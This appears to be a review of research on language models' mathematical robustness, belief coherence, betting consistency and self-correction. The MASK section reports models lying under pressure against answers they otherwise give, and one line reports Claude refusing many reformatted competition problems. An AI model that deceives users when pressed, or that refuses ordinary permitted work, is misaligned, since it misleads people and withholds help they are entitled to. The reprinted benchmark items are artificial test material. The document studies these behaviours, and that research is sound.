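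This shifts the dispute from statistics to how many errors a model can make and still be said to have a method. Ivanova and colleagues note that people also make arithmetic mistakes, and they treat these as separate from reasoning, which they define as turning the text into the right operations. When they gave two small models plain addition problems, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and as more digits had to be carried. A general procedure with a small risk of error at each step would produce the same pattern. But this doesn't explain failures when only the names change, because the arithmetic stays the same. Those failures are closer to prompt sensitivity.

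A fall in the average score would be more informative than a spread around it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for a fall by comparing the 50 variant scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. But Gemma2-9B's original score of 87 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its average on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions that Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

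The variants may also have been harder. The one template that the paper prints in full is based on a question about a child's toys, with 14 bouncy balls and 62 toys altogether. The template draws the number of balls from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, so both are always larger than in the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 82.1% of the time with these ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more realistic ones. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost in the original study. But the estimated difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points, and a single template is weak evidence about all 100.

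### A re-evaluation of 20 models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test of names and numbers on 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that takes into account that an original and its 50 variants share a template:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + uₜ

p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and uₜ is how easy template t is for the language model. The coefficient b measures the effect of being a variant. To see how much b depended on which templates were used, the researchers fitted the equation to 2,000 random resamples of them.

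Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. At the usual 5% threshold, one model in 20 would show a significant difference by chance on average. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only the drop for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, remained significant. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. A hundred templates are too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance in a single model. The instruction-trained Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points and still missed the significance threshold, even before correction. But the agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 100 original questions. Anything that made those questions easier than their variants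 would lower every model's score on the variants.

Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants were larger, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined the ranges and judged that they did not increase much overall. To measure how demanding the arithmetic was, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that every extra digit adds about 1. Among the eight models with a significant drop in accuracy, larger numbers went with lower accuracy in four, and taking number size into account made the drop no longer significant in four. Arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the original study, 98.9% of the equations that the instruction-trained Gemma2-9B wrote were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. That difference would lower accuracy on a three-step problem by just under 2 points, but the model's accuracy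 fell by 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 in the rerun.

The eight models also responded differently when the researchers changed the form of the worked examples. Phi-2, the only model whose drop remained after the correction, no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short Python program and left the calculation to the computer. This suggests that it could set up the problems but had trouble with the arithmetic. Gemma-2B improved on the variants when it first listed the given quantities, perhaps because it had been losing track of which number belonged to what, but it solved fewer than one in five questions in either format. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the reworded examples were in ordinary language, but scored about as well as before when it wrote a program. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than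 patterns learned in training.

These profiles are tentative. A drop can be significant with one prompt and not with another even if its size changes little. Gemma2-9B, for example, lost 7.9 points with the original prompt, which counted as significant, and 5.5 with a simple rewording of the examples, which did not. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the newest are from 2024.

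The rerun also raises doubts about some of the original figures. *GSM-Symbolic* lists the same average and standard deviation on the variants for the basic and instruction-trained versions of five models. Both versions of Gemma-7B have 25.6%, for example, although the basic version had scored 50% on the originals and the instruction-trained version 33%. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely on 5,000 questions, so some of these results probably belong to only one of the two versions. Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants for the basic Gemma-7B, a loss of 0.3 points instead of about 24.

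A model that had only memorized the final answers to GSM8K would fail nearly every variant, since new numbers usually require a new answer. Most of these models solved almost as many variants as originals, so memorized answers can't explain most of their success. Mirzadeh and colleagues have a more abstract kind of pattern matching in mind, which concerns the steps of a solution. But a stored sequence of steps with gaps for the numbers is itself a general method for problems of one type. The harder test is whether the model applies the steps because of what the problem states or because the problem looks familiar.

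### Details that may or may not matter

Chance and number size can't explain drops as large as those in GSM-NoOp, where GPT-4o lost 32 points on thousands of questions. Some of the added clauses were irrelevant, but others may not have been. An irrelevant one appears in a problem where Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview left the donated items out of the comparison. That is at least understandable, because the question states the donation as a condition, and people seldom mention a fact for no reason, especially in a school problem.

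An informal rerun published as a forum post in 2026 tested this possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were not public, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, which yielded 945 usable questions. Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. The testers then kept only the questions whose added clauses GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. On these, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One rejected clause was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A model that adjusted the score for this would have been marked wrong, even though its answer may well have been right.

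The result is suggestive, but the rerun has limits. Only 117 of the 945 questions survived the sorting, too few to rule out a real loss of a few points. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which supports the result, but language models made both selections and one of those models had written the clauses. The sorting may also have removed the most tempting distractors together with the ambiguous ones. For example, a careless reader might subtract small kiwis from a total, but not siblings from a head count. The rerun therefore shows that many clauses of this type are ambiguous, but not how newer models handle a clause that is both irrelevant and tempting.

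*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that inserting sentences without numbers into school word problems lowered the scores of more than half of the models by 2 to 10 points. Sentences with numbers lowered scores much more as they accumulated. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had the best starting score, fell from 94.1% to 67.3%. Commercial models were less affected. This pattern could come from a habit of using every number in a problem, or from a reasonable assumption that numbers in a word problem are there for a purpose.

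### Changed conditions and changed stories

The opposite error is to ignore a detail that matters. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. The two problems in each pair differ slightly in wording but have completely different solutions. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

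DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the familiar versions and 22.7% on the altered ones, while o1 scored 86.1% and 29.9%. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 52 points. Reasoning at length before answering raised scores on the familiar problems but helped little on the altered ones. To check whether the models had taken the changes for typing errors, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0%, but the average fall was still 47 points. The instruction also made some models too literal, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the familiar problems dropped from 81.9% to 44.4%.

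The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose familiar problems that leading models could already solve, and some altered problems have no solution, which is unusual for a school puzzle. Neither seems enough to explain a 50-point gap. The study is better evidence of overlearned solutions than *GSM-Symbolic*, and it refines the idea. Yan and colleagues told the problem writers not to change only the numbers, reasoning that models cope well with new ones. Their results suggest that these models had methods general enough to take any numbers, but applied them to problems where they did not belong. All the models are from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect in current ones is unknown.

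Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, kept each problem's numbers and answer but changed the story and the letters used for unknowns. For example, a problem about dog walkers became one about book collectors. Any method that solves the original should also solve the variant. Of 34 models, 28 did worse on the 520 variants than on the 130 originals. A small model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.6% to 91.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stable at about 96%, and GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9%, a drop equivalent to one question in the original set.

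Language models wrote the variants and the researchers checked them by hand, but the example printed in the paper is not equivalent to the original question. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and moving x dogs from Nate to Denali changes the ratio to (16 + x) / (12 − x). In the variant, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives Alice y signed copies. Unless these are also first editions, Alice still has 16 first editions, and the ratio becomes 16 / (12 − y). The literal solution is then y = 8, but the answer key has 5, so a careful solver could be marked wrong. Because all 34 models were tested on the same variants, a few such flaws could slightly lower most models' scores. They would not explain why some small models lost around 10 points while GPT-5 lost less than one.

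### Harder mathematics

School problems have become too easy to separate the best models, so later tests use competition mathematics. For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts alter 400 olympiad problems with new numbers, new names, distractors or a complete reformulation. Every model they compared did worse on the altered versions. But some alterations also made the problems harder. In one case the experts replaced a variable with a specific value to make the pattern harder to guess, and in another they changed what the problem asked for. The scores therefore don't show how much of the drop, if any, came from memorised material no longer helping and how much came from the added difficulty.

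*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the layout of problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, in 13 fixed ways. Frontier models mostly remained accurate, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, while some open models lost more than half of their accuracy on average. In a second experiment, open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters solved several unrelated problems one after another in the same context and became less accurate on the later ones. The models' own earlier work seems to distract them. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to intermediate steps that clutter the context.

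The strongest models still fail on some altered problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition on explaining how models reason, lists cases in which frontier models lose accuracy on changed versions of olympiad-style problems. The changes include new names, irrelevant information and conditions that leave a problem without a solution. The organisers present these cases as examples of what their method can find, so they are evidence that such failures still occur, but not of how often.

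## Whether answers to connected questions fit together

A model can give the same answer under every wording of a question and still contradict itself on a related question. It might always answer yes when asked whether a patient has diabetes, and also always answer yes when asked whether the same patient is free of diabetes. Such a model is steady but not coherent, since its two answers can't both be true. Researchers have tested coherence mainly by comparing a model's answers to a statement and its negation, its probabilities before and after new evidence, and its stated probabilities with its decisions.

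### Four ways for answers to clash

A statement and its negation can't both be true. If a model answers yes to both "Does this patient have diabetes?" and "Is this patient free of diabetes?", one of the answers must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the diagnosis.

If the model gives probabilities instead, the two should sum to 100%. Answers of 70% and 50% sum to 120%. Someone who acted on them would pay up to $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the patient has diabetes, and up to $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the patient doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so a buyer of both at those prices loses $0.20 either way.

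Bayes' rule says how new evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after it. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% probability of diabetes, and estimates that a certain test is positive for 80% of people with diabetes and 20% of people without it. After a positive test, the probability should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so an answer of 80% would contradict the model's earlier figures.

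A model's bets should also match its stated probabilities. If a bet gains 2 points when the patient has diabetes and loses 1 point otherwise, its expected gain at a probability of 40% is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. A model whose stated probability is 40% should therefore accept the bet if it is maximising expected points. Refusing is less clearly a fault than the other three, because a risk-averse agent may turn down a favourable bet.

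Some incoherence comes from random variation between draws, which also explains some of the differences between answers when a question is reworded. If a model's reported probability for the same prompt ranges from 60% to 80%, the probabilities it gives for a statement and its negation will seldom sum to exactly 100%, even if their averages do. A deviation suggests a systematic cause only if it remains after averaging over repeated draws.

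### Early findings

One early measure of belief compared a model's reactions to a statement and to its negation. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) presents a statement E and then its negation to a model, records the probability of the reply "True" in each case, and calculates

w = [P(True | E) − P(True | not E)] / [P(True | E) + P(True | not E)]

If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3, w is 0.5. If it gives both 0.9, w is 0, the same value as for a model that cannot tell whether the statement is true. However, w does not reflect all incoherence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 also give 0.5, although they sum to 0.8, while 0.9 and 0.3 sum to 1.2.

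Other tests concerned entailment. One statement entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is. Someone who accepts that all birds have wings and that a sparrow is a bird should accept that a sparrow has wings. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested such inferences in Claude and Mistral models. Larger models tended to be somewhat more coherent, but the old Claude 1.2 was the most accurate and coherent of all.

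Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer the corresponding question about B, a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the problem lay in how they stored or retrieved what they had learned in training. The failure is closer to forgetting than to contradiction, because a model that can't name Pfeiffer's son has not denied that he is Tom Cruise.

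In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether language models' probability judgements satisfied identities that any set of probabilities must obey, such as P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The models often violated these identities in ways that resembled human errors. When they judged the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for probabilities near the middle of the range and least near 0 and 1, as people's answers do.

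To explain both patterns, Zhu and Griffiths draw a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. In this theory, a person brings N instances to mind, counts the k instances in which the event happens, and reports (k + β) / (N + 2β), where β pulls the report towards one half. With N = 10 and β = 1, an event with a probability of 0.6 gets an average report of about 0.58. If the event can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.3, each way gets an average report of about 0.33, for a total of about 0.67. The reports therefore break the identity even though the underlying probabilities obey it. If language models work similarly, incoherent reports are poor evidence that the underlying estimates are incoherent.

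Coherence tests are useful in forecasting because nobody can check a forecast's accuracy until the event is decided. Paleka and colleagues (2024) generated logically related questions and scored forecasters by how much a trader could win for certain by betting against their answers. Less coherent forecasters tended to prove less accurate once the events were decided.

### Updates and bets that contradict stated probabilities

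In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models act on their own probabilities. Four were closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three were open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In one task in the first version of the study, from November 2025, a model estimated the probability that a patient had diabetes, then estimated it again after receiving evidence. Pal and colleagues compared the second estimate with the correct update of the first under Bayes' rule.

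The abstract reports an average difference of up to 30%, while the results discussion reports mismatches of about 24% to 50%. These figures may disagree because the study's measure squares each difference before averaging, which gives large errors more weight than a simple average would. The comparison also depends on the probability of the evidence for patients with and without diabetes. If either probability is wrong, a model will appear to update badly even when it follows the rule.

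On the update task, models that updated more consistently also tended to be more accurate and better calibrated (rank correlation 0.96). Part of this correlation arises because the measures of consistency and accuracy both use the second estimate, so erratic estimates would worsen both. Even so, the task gives little reason to think that accurate, well-calibrated models remain incoherent. The betting results are better evidence for that.

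The betting task began with a fair coin. A model had $100 and could bet on heads at a market probability of 25%. An agent that values every dollar equally should bet everything on heads, since the true probability is twice the market's. An agent with logarithmic utility, for whom losing everything would be infinitely bad, should bet about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got the amounts exactly right, and every model except Gemma bet on the right side throughout.

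Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's probability for each event, showed it the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best amount than a bet of zero would have been. The direction of the bets under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 90%, so the bets weren't random.

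The market probability is evidence, and the models saw it only when they placed their bets. A model that had estimated 60% might reasonably lower its estimate to 45% after seeing a market probability of 30%. Under logarithmic utility, it should then bet less, but still on yes. Deference to the market can therefore explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side.

A mistaken betting rule could explain those. Suppose a model thinks an event has a 30% probability and the market price implies 10%. By the model's estimate, the profitable bet is yes, because the market underrates the event. But a model that bets on whichever outcome it thinks is more likely would choose no. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Such a model would have a usable probability but misapply it.

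A revised version of the paper replaces the update task with a search task. The model could answer a trivia question itself or use a tool that, according to the prompt, returned reliably correct answers. It was supposed to use the tool only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but how often they searched was almost unrelated to confidence for Mistral when measured by its stated confidence, and for Llama when measured by token probabilities.

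Across the tasks in the revised version, consistency correlated on average at 0.51 with task performance and 0.17 with calibration. Pal and colleagues conclude that acting on one's confidence is a largely separate ability from having well-calibrated confidence. These correlations are weak evidence for that, because with seven models a rank correlation must reach roughly 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller open models, so inconsistency was a problem for at least some strong models.

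Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations are both partly right. Their methods may fail to capture the confidence that guides a model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence of that kind. Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. Four models without extended reasoning answered questions, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence tracked that decision more closely than whether the answer was right. If a reported confidence of 90% partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, treating it as the probability that the answer is correct will make some sensible decisions look irrational.

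Other evidence suggests that the fault lies in how models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) penalised wrong answers and let models abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 90%. The models' stated confidence was informative about their accuracy, yet they kept answering when penalties were high. Abstaining whenever the stated confidence was too low for the penalty would have scored much better.

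### Predicting sixteen responses from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder looked for a pattern across many responses, because a mismatch between one stated probability and one bet can't show whether a model's responses have any common basis. They assumed that each response might reflect a belief only imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game of Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest, it read a transcript and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

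The model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it made a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, it made decisions under stated conditions. For example, it might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a sick patient was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. These three conditions are equivalent for an agent that maximises its average result, because 4p is greater than 1 − p exactly when p, the probability of disease, is above 20%. Other prompts used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

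Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For each yes-or-no decision, the equation is

logit Pr(action | z) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Each decision prompt has its own a and b. The slope b has to be positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely, and a larger b makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. The two are equally likely where logit(z) = −a / b. If a is 2.77 and b is 2, that point is at z = 20%, and the model acts with probability 88% when z is 40% and with probability 16% when z is 10%. With the same threshold and a slope of 10, the probabilities are above 99% and below 1%. A further equation makes z the average of the model's numerical probability reports, which prevents the scale of z from being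 arbitrary.

To test the assumption, the researchers first estimated a and b for each prompt from training cases. Then they took a new case and looked at only some of the responses to it, such as the three judgements of likelihood. They worked out which values of z would make those responses likely, and used the equation to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the judgements from the decisions alone.

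The measure of success was concordance. Among pairs of patients in which the model chose to screen one and not the other, concordance is the share in which the prediction gave the higher probability of screening to the one the model chose. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions depended on z only weakly and with a good deal of noise.

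The gap between strong and weak models may be wider than the scores show. The analysis kept only cases in which all 16 replies followed the required format. This rule excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose decisions Smolin and Wilder examined in detail. If Llama's unusable replies came from cases that were hard for it, the remaining cases were the easier ones to predict.

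For the best models, the numerical probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of z estimated from all the other responses. Pal and colleagues' betting study measures something different, which is why its findings can seem to conflict with this result. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% but accepts bets only above 50%, when the odds imply a threshold of 33%. It turns down a bet it should accept, and Pal and colleagues count this as a failure. Smolin and Wilder's equation, once fitted to the 50% threshold, can predict the refusal correctly.

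Smolin and Wilder found thresholds of this kind. Weaker models often needed a higher z before they would act when the decision was presented as a bet, although risk aversion could explain some of this. In GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences had mostly disappeared, and the thresholds were close to the instructed ones. This is evidence of progress because the models in the betting study were from 2025 or earlier. But Smolin and Wilder's prompts state the odds explicitly and use only four thresholds, whereas Metaculus questions require a comparison with a different market probability each time. Neither study ran its models on the other's task, so newer models and easier tasks could both have contributed to the better results.

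### Whether the facts of each case explain the fit

High concordance is not enough to establish a belief, because all 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile. Suppose a program had 16 unrelated formulas, one for each prompt, and all of them gave a higher output for older patients. The outputs would put the patients in the same order, and a single number fitted to some of them would predict the rest. That number would be a stand-in for age, and nobody would say that the program had a belief about kidney disease. Wilder similarly argues in a blog post about the project that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. In his view, the prediction has to work by treating the system as at least roughly rational.

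One of the paper's checks tests whether a model uses separate formulas that weigh the facts differently. If a model based its bets on age and its screening decisions on blood pressure, two hidden numbers would predict its responses better than one. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version with two numbers to all nine models in all three domains, and the predictions hardly changed. This counts against separate formulas of this kind. But the program that always uses age would also pass, because it needs only one number.

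Predicting responses in a new framing is a more demanding check. Here the researchers used one equation for all the decisions with a stated condition:

logit Pr(action) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, and α and β are the same for every framing. The researchers estimated α and β from two framings, such as probability thresholds and costs, and predicted responses in the third, such as bets. They also estimated them from two domains and predicted responses in the third. For the most capable models the predictions remained very accurate, with concordance close to 1 in some tests and around 60% to 80% of the variation explained. For less capable models they were much worse than before.

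Nothing in the program with 16 formulas would make it pass this check. Its outputs all rise with age, but nothing ties the point at which it accepts a bet to the odds, or makes that point match the one in its screening decisions. A formula about kidney patients also wouldn't apply to werewolves. The relation that carries over from one domain to another is between how likely the event seems and how likely it must be to justify acting. That relation is much of what distinguishes a degree of belief from a summary of the facts.

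Another check tests whether z contains everything about the true outcome that the model uses in its decisions. Among patients with the same z, those the model chose to screen should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. If they are more likely to have it, the model used information that z lacks. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had earlier derived this condition from decision theory for any agent that approximately maximises its expected utility. In highly capable models, Smolin and Wilder found violations that averaged less than 5% relative to how common the outcome was.

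The low figure is less impressive than it looks. The measure multiplies the difference in disease rates by π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the model acts at a given z. If a model almost always acts above its threshold and almost never below it, π is close to 0 or 1 at nearly every z, so the product is close to zero even if the few exceptions are very informative. Strong models behave roughly this way, so they would score well partly because their decisions are sharp.

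Unlike these checks, a separate branching test holds the facts constant. In that test, responses that followed the same written reasoning generally predicted one another better than responses that shared only the case, so the facts alone don't determine z.

Together, the checks make unrelated formulas an unlikely explanation for the strongest models' answers. But they don't rule out a simpler process than a stored belief. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could work out roughly the same probability from the profile all 16 times and compare it with the threshold each time. Whether reliably arriving at the same estimate amounts to a belief depends on what a belief is. Interpretationists attribute to a system whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is roughly rational, so they could count this as a belief. Smolin and Wilder say that a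 sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The results also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, with all the evidence in the prompt. The kidney-disease prompts always ask about the probability that the patient has the disease, never the probability that the patient does not, so a model could fit the equation perfectly and still give the two outcomes probabilities that sum to 120%. Yamin and colleagues accept that an agent's reports can express its beliefs truthfully even if they don't form a valid probability distribution.

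### Larger models and longer conversations

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie, which requires first establishing what they believe. The researchers asked a model about each of 1,500 propositions, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they added two indirect questions. If the model gave conflicting answers or answered that it did not know, they counted it as having no belief about that proposition. Larger models passed more of these consistency checks.

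Learning more facts could account for much of that improvement. A model that hasn't learned the poverty rate will give estimates that differ from one reply to the next. Across 27 models, accuracy on the same questions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the computation used in training. Larger models may therefore have been more consistent because they had learned more of the answers, without being any better at connecting one answer to another.

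When pressured to say something false, many models contradicted answers they gave consistently without pressure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Ren and colleagues count these contradictions as lies. A lie presupposes a belief, so a pair of conflicting answers can count for or against belief, depending on the circumstances. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as an answer consistent with its responses to related questions, so their results can't settle whether belief requires consistency.

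More recent evidence suggests that training matters as well as size. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) repeatedly asked models questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow material to study an unusual trait typically contradicted themselves a great deal, for example by taking incompatible positions on introspection or AI safety. Results from such models may therefore not apply to ordinary ones.

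In a conversation, later answers also have to fit what has already happened. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model says that the object is alive and later says that it is not, it has openly contradicted itself. But its choice could also change, say from a violin to a cello, without any contradiction in the transcript, as long as every answer so far is true of both.

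New information should change some of a model's answers and leave others unchanged. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, found that models often did this very badly as information accumulated, and that training considerably reduced the failures.

Such failures are difficult to tell from ordinary mistakes, since a model may contradict an earlier answer simply because it can't solve the problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) therefore used multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, to test whether a model kept its choice once the context had grown without also testing whether it knew the answer. Larger size alone did not improve consistency, in contrast to the MASK results, where knowledge may have played a part. Further training on code and mathematics did make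 models more consistent, but it also led to more logical failures when they reasoned from their choices.

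## Self-review that reverses correct answers

A language model asked to check its own answer may correct a mistake, but it may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which is called a harmful flip. In experiments from 2023, self-review lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. Later studies found both gains and losses, depending on the accuracy of the first answers, the wording of the review prompt, and the model's training.

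### Reviewing without new information

Intrinsic self-correction is a model's revision of its own answer without new evidence, tools or outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this setting in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. To test it, they used three prompts in sequence. They asked the model a question, asked it to review its answer and describe any problems, then asked the question again with the first answer and the review still in the context. Suppose a model has answered 6 to the car-park problem. The review can succeed only if the same network, given the same facts and its own wrong answer, works out that 3 + 2 is 5.

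Unlike self-review, other kinds of correction add new information. A calculator could supply its own result, and a second model might not share the first one's mistake. An experimenter with the answer key could ask for a review only when the answer is wrong, which would make the request itself a sign of error. A user's objection adds an opinion to the context, so reversals after an objection are a separate matter.

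### The experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues used GSM8K, the school word problems that *GSM-Symbolic* later turned into templates, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions from each set, and the other models answered 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before review, after one review and after two.

| Model | GSM8K: before | One review | Two reviews | CommonSenseQA: before | One review | Two reviews |
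|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these losses are small enough to be chance. GPT-4-Turbo's one-point loss on CommonSenseQA after two reviews amounts to two questions. The losses of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and Llama 2 on both tests are far too large to be chance. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

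Earlier work by Kim and colleagues (2023) had found that self-correction raised accuracy, by around 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. But their procedure used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never reviewed a correct answer and could not reverse one. When Huang and colleagues followed the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but without the key it fell to 38.1%. Under the rule, even a model that chose a new option at random after each wrong answer would improve.

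A review can also appear to help because its prompt contains better instructions than the first prompt. This happened in a writing task with set constraints. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the review lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

One round of review also takes three calls to the model rather than one. Those calls could instead be used to sample several answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a related method, debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%.

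### Harm rate and recovery rate

A single accuracy figure combines two opposite effects. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates them for 29 open models. The harm rate h is the share of initially correct answers that the review makes wrong, and the recovery rate r is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right. If a is the accuracy before the review, then

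change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Two of Zhang's results show how much depends on a. The first is from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the second is from GSM8K.

| Model and test | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 |

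The 70B model first answered 2,921 of the 3,270 BoolQ questions correctly, or 89.3%. After self-review, it got 159 of those questions wrong, a harm rate of 5.4%, and corrected 122 of its 349 errors, a recovery rate of 35.0%. Accuracy changed by 0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054, a loss of 1.1 points.

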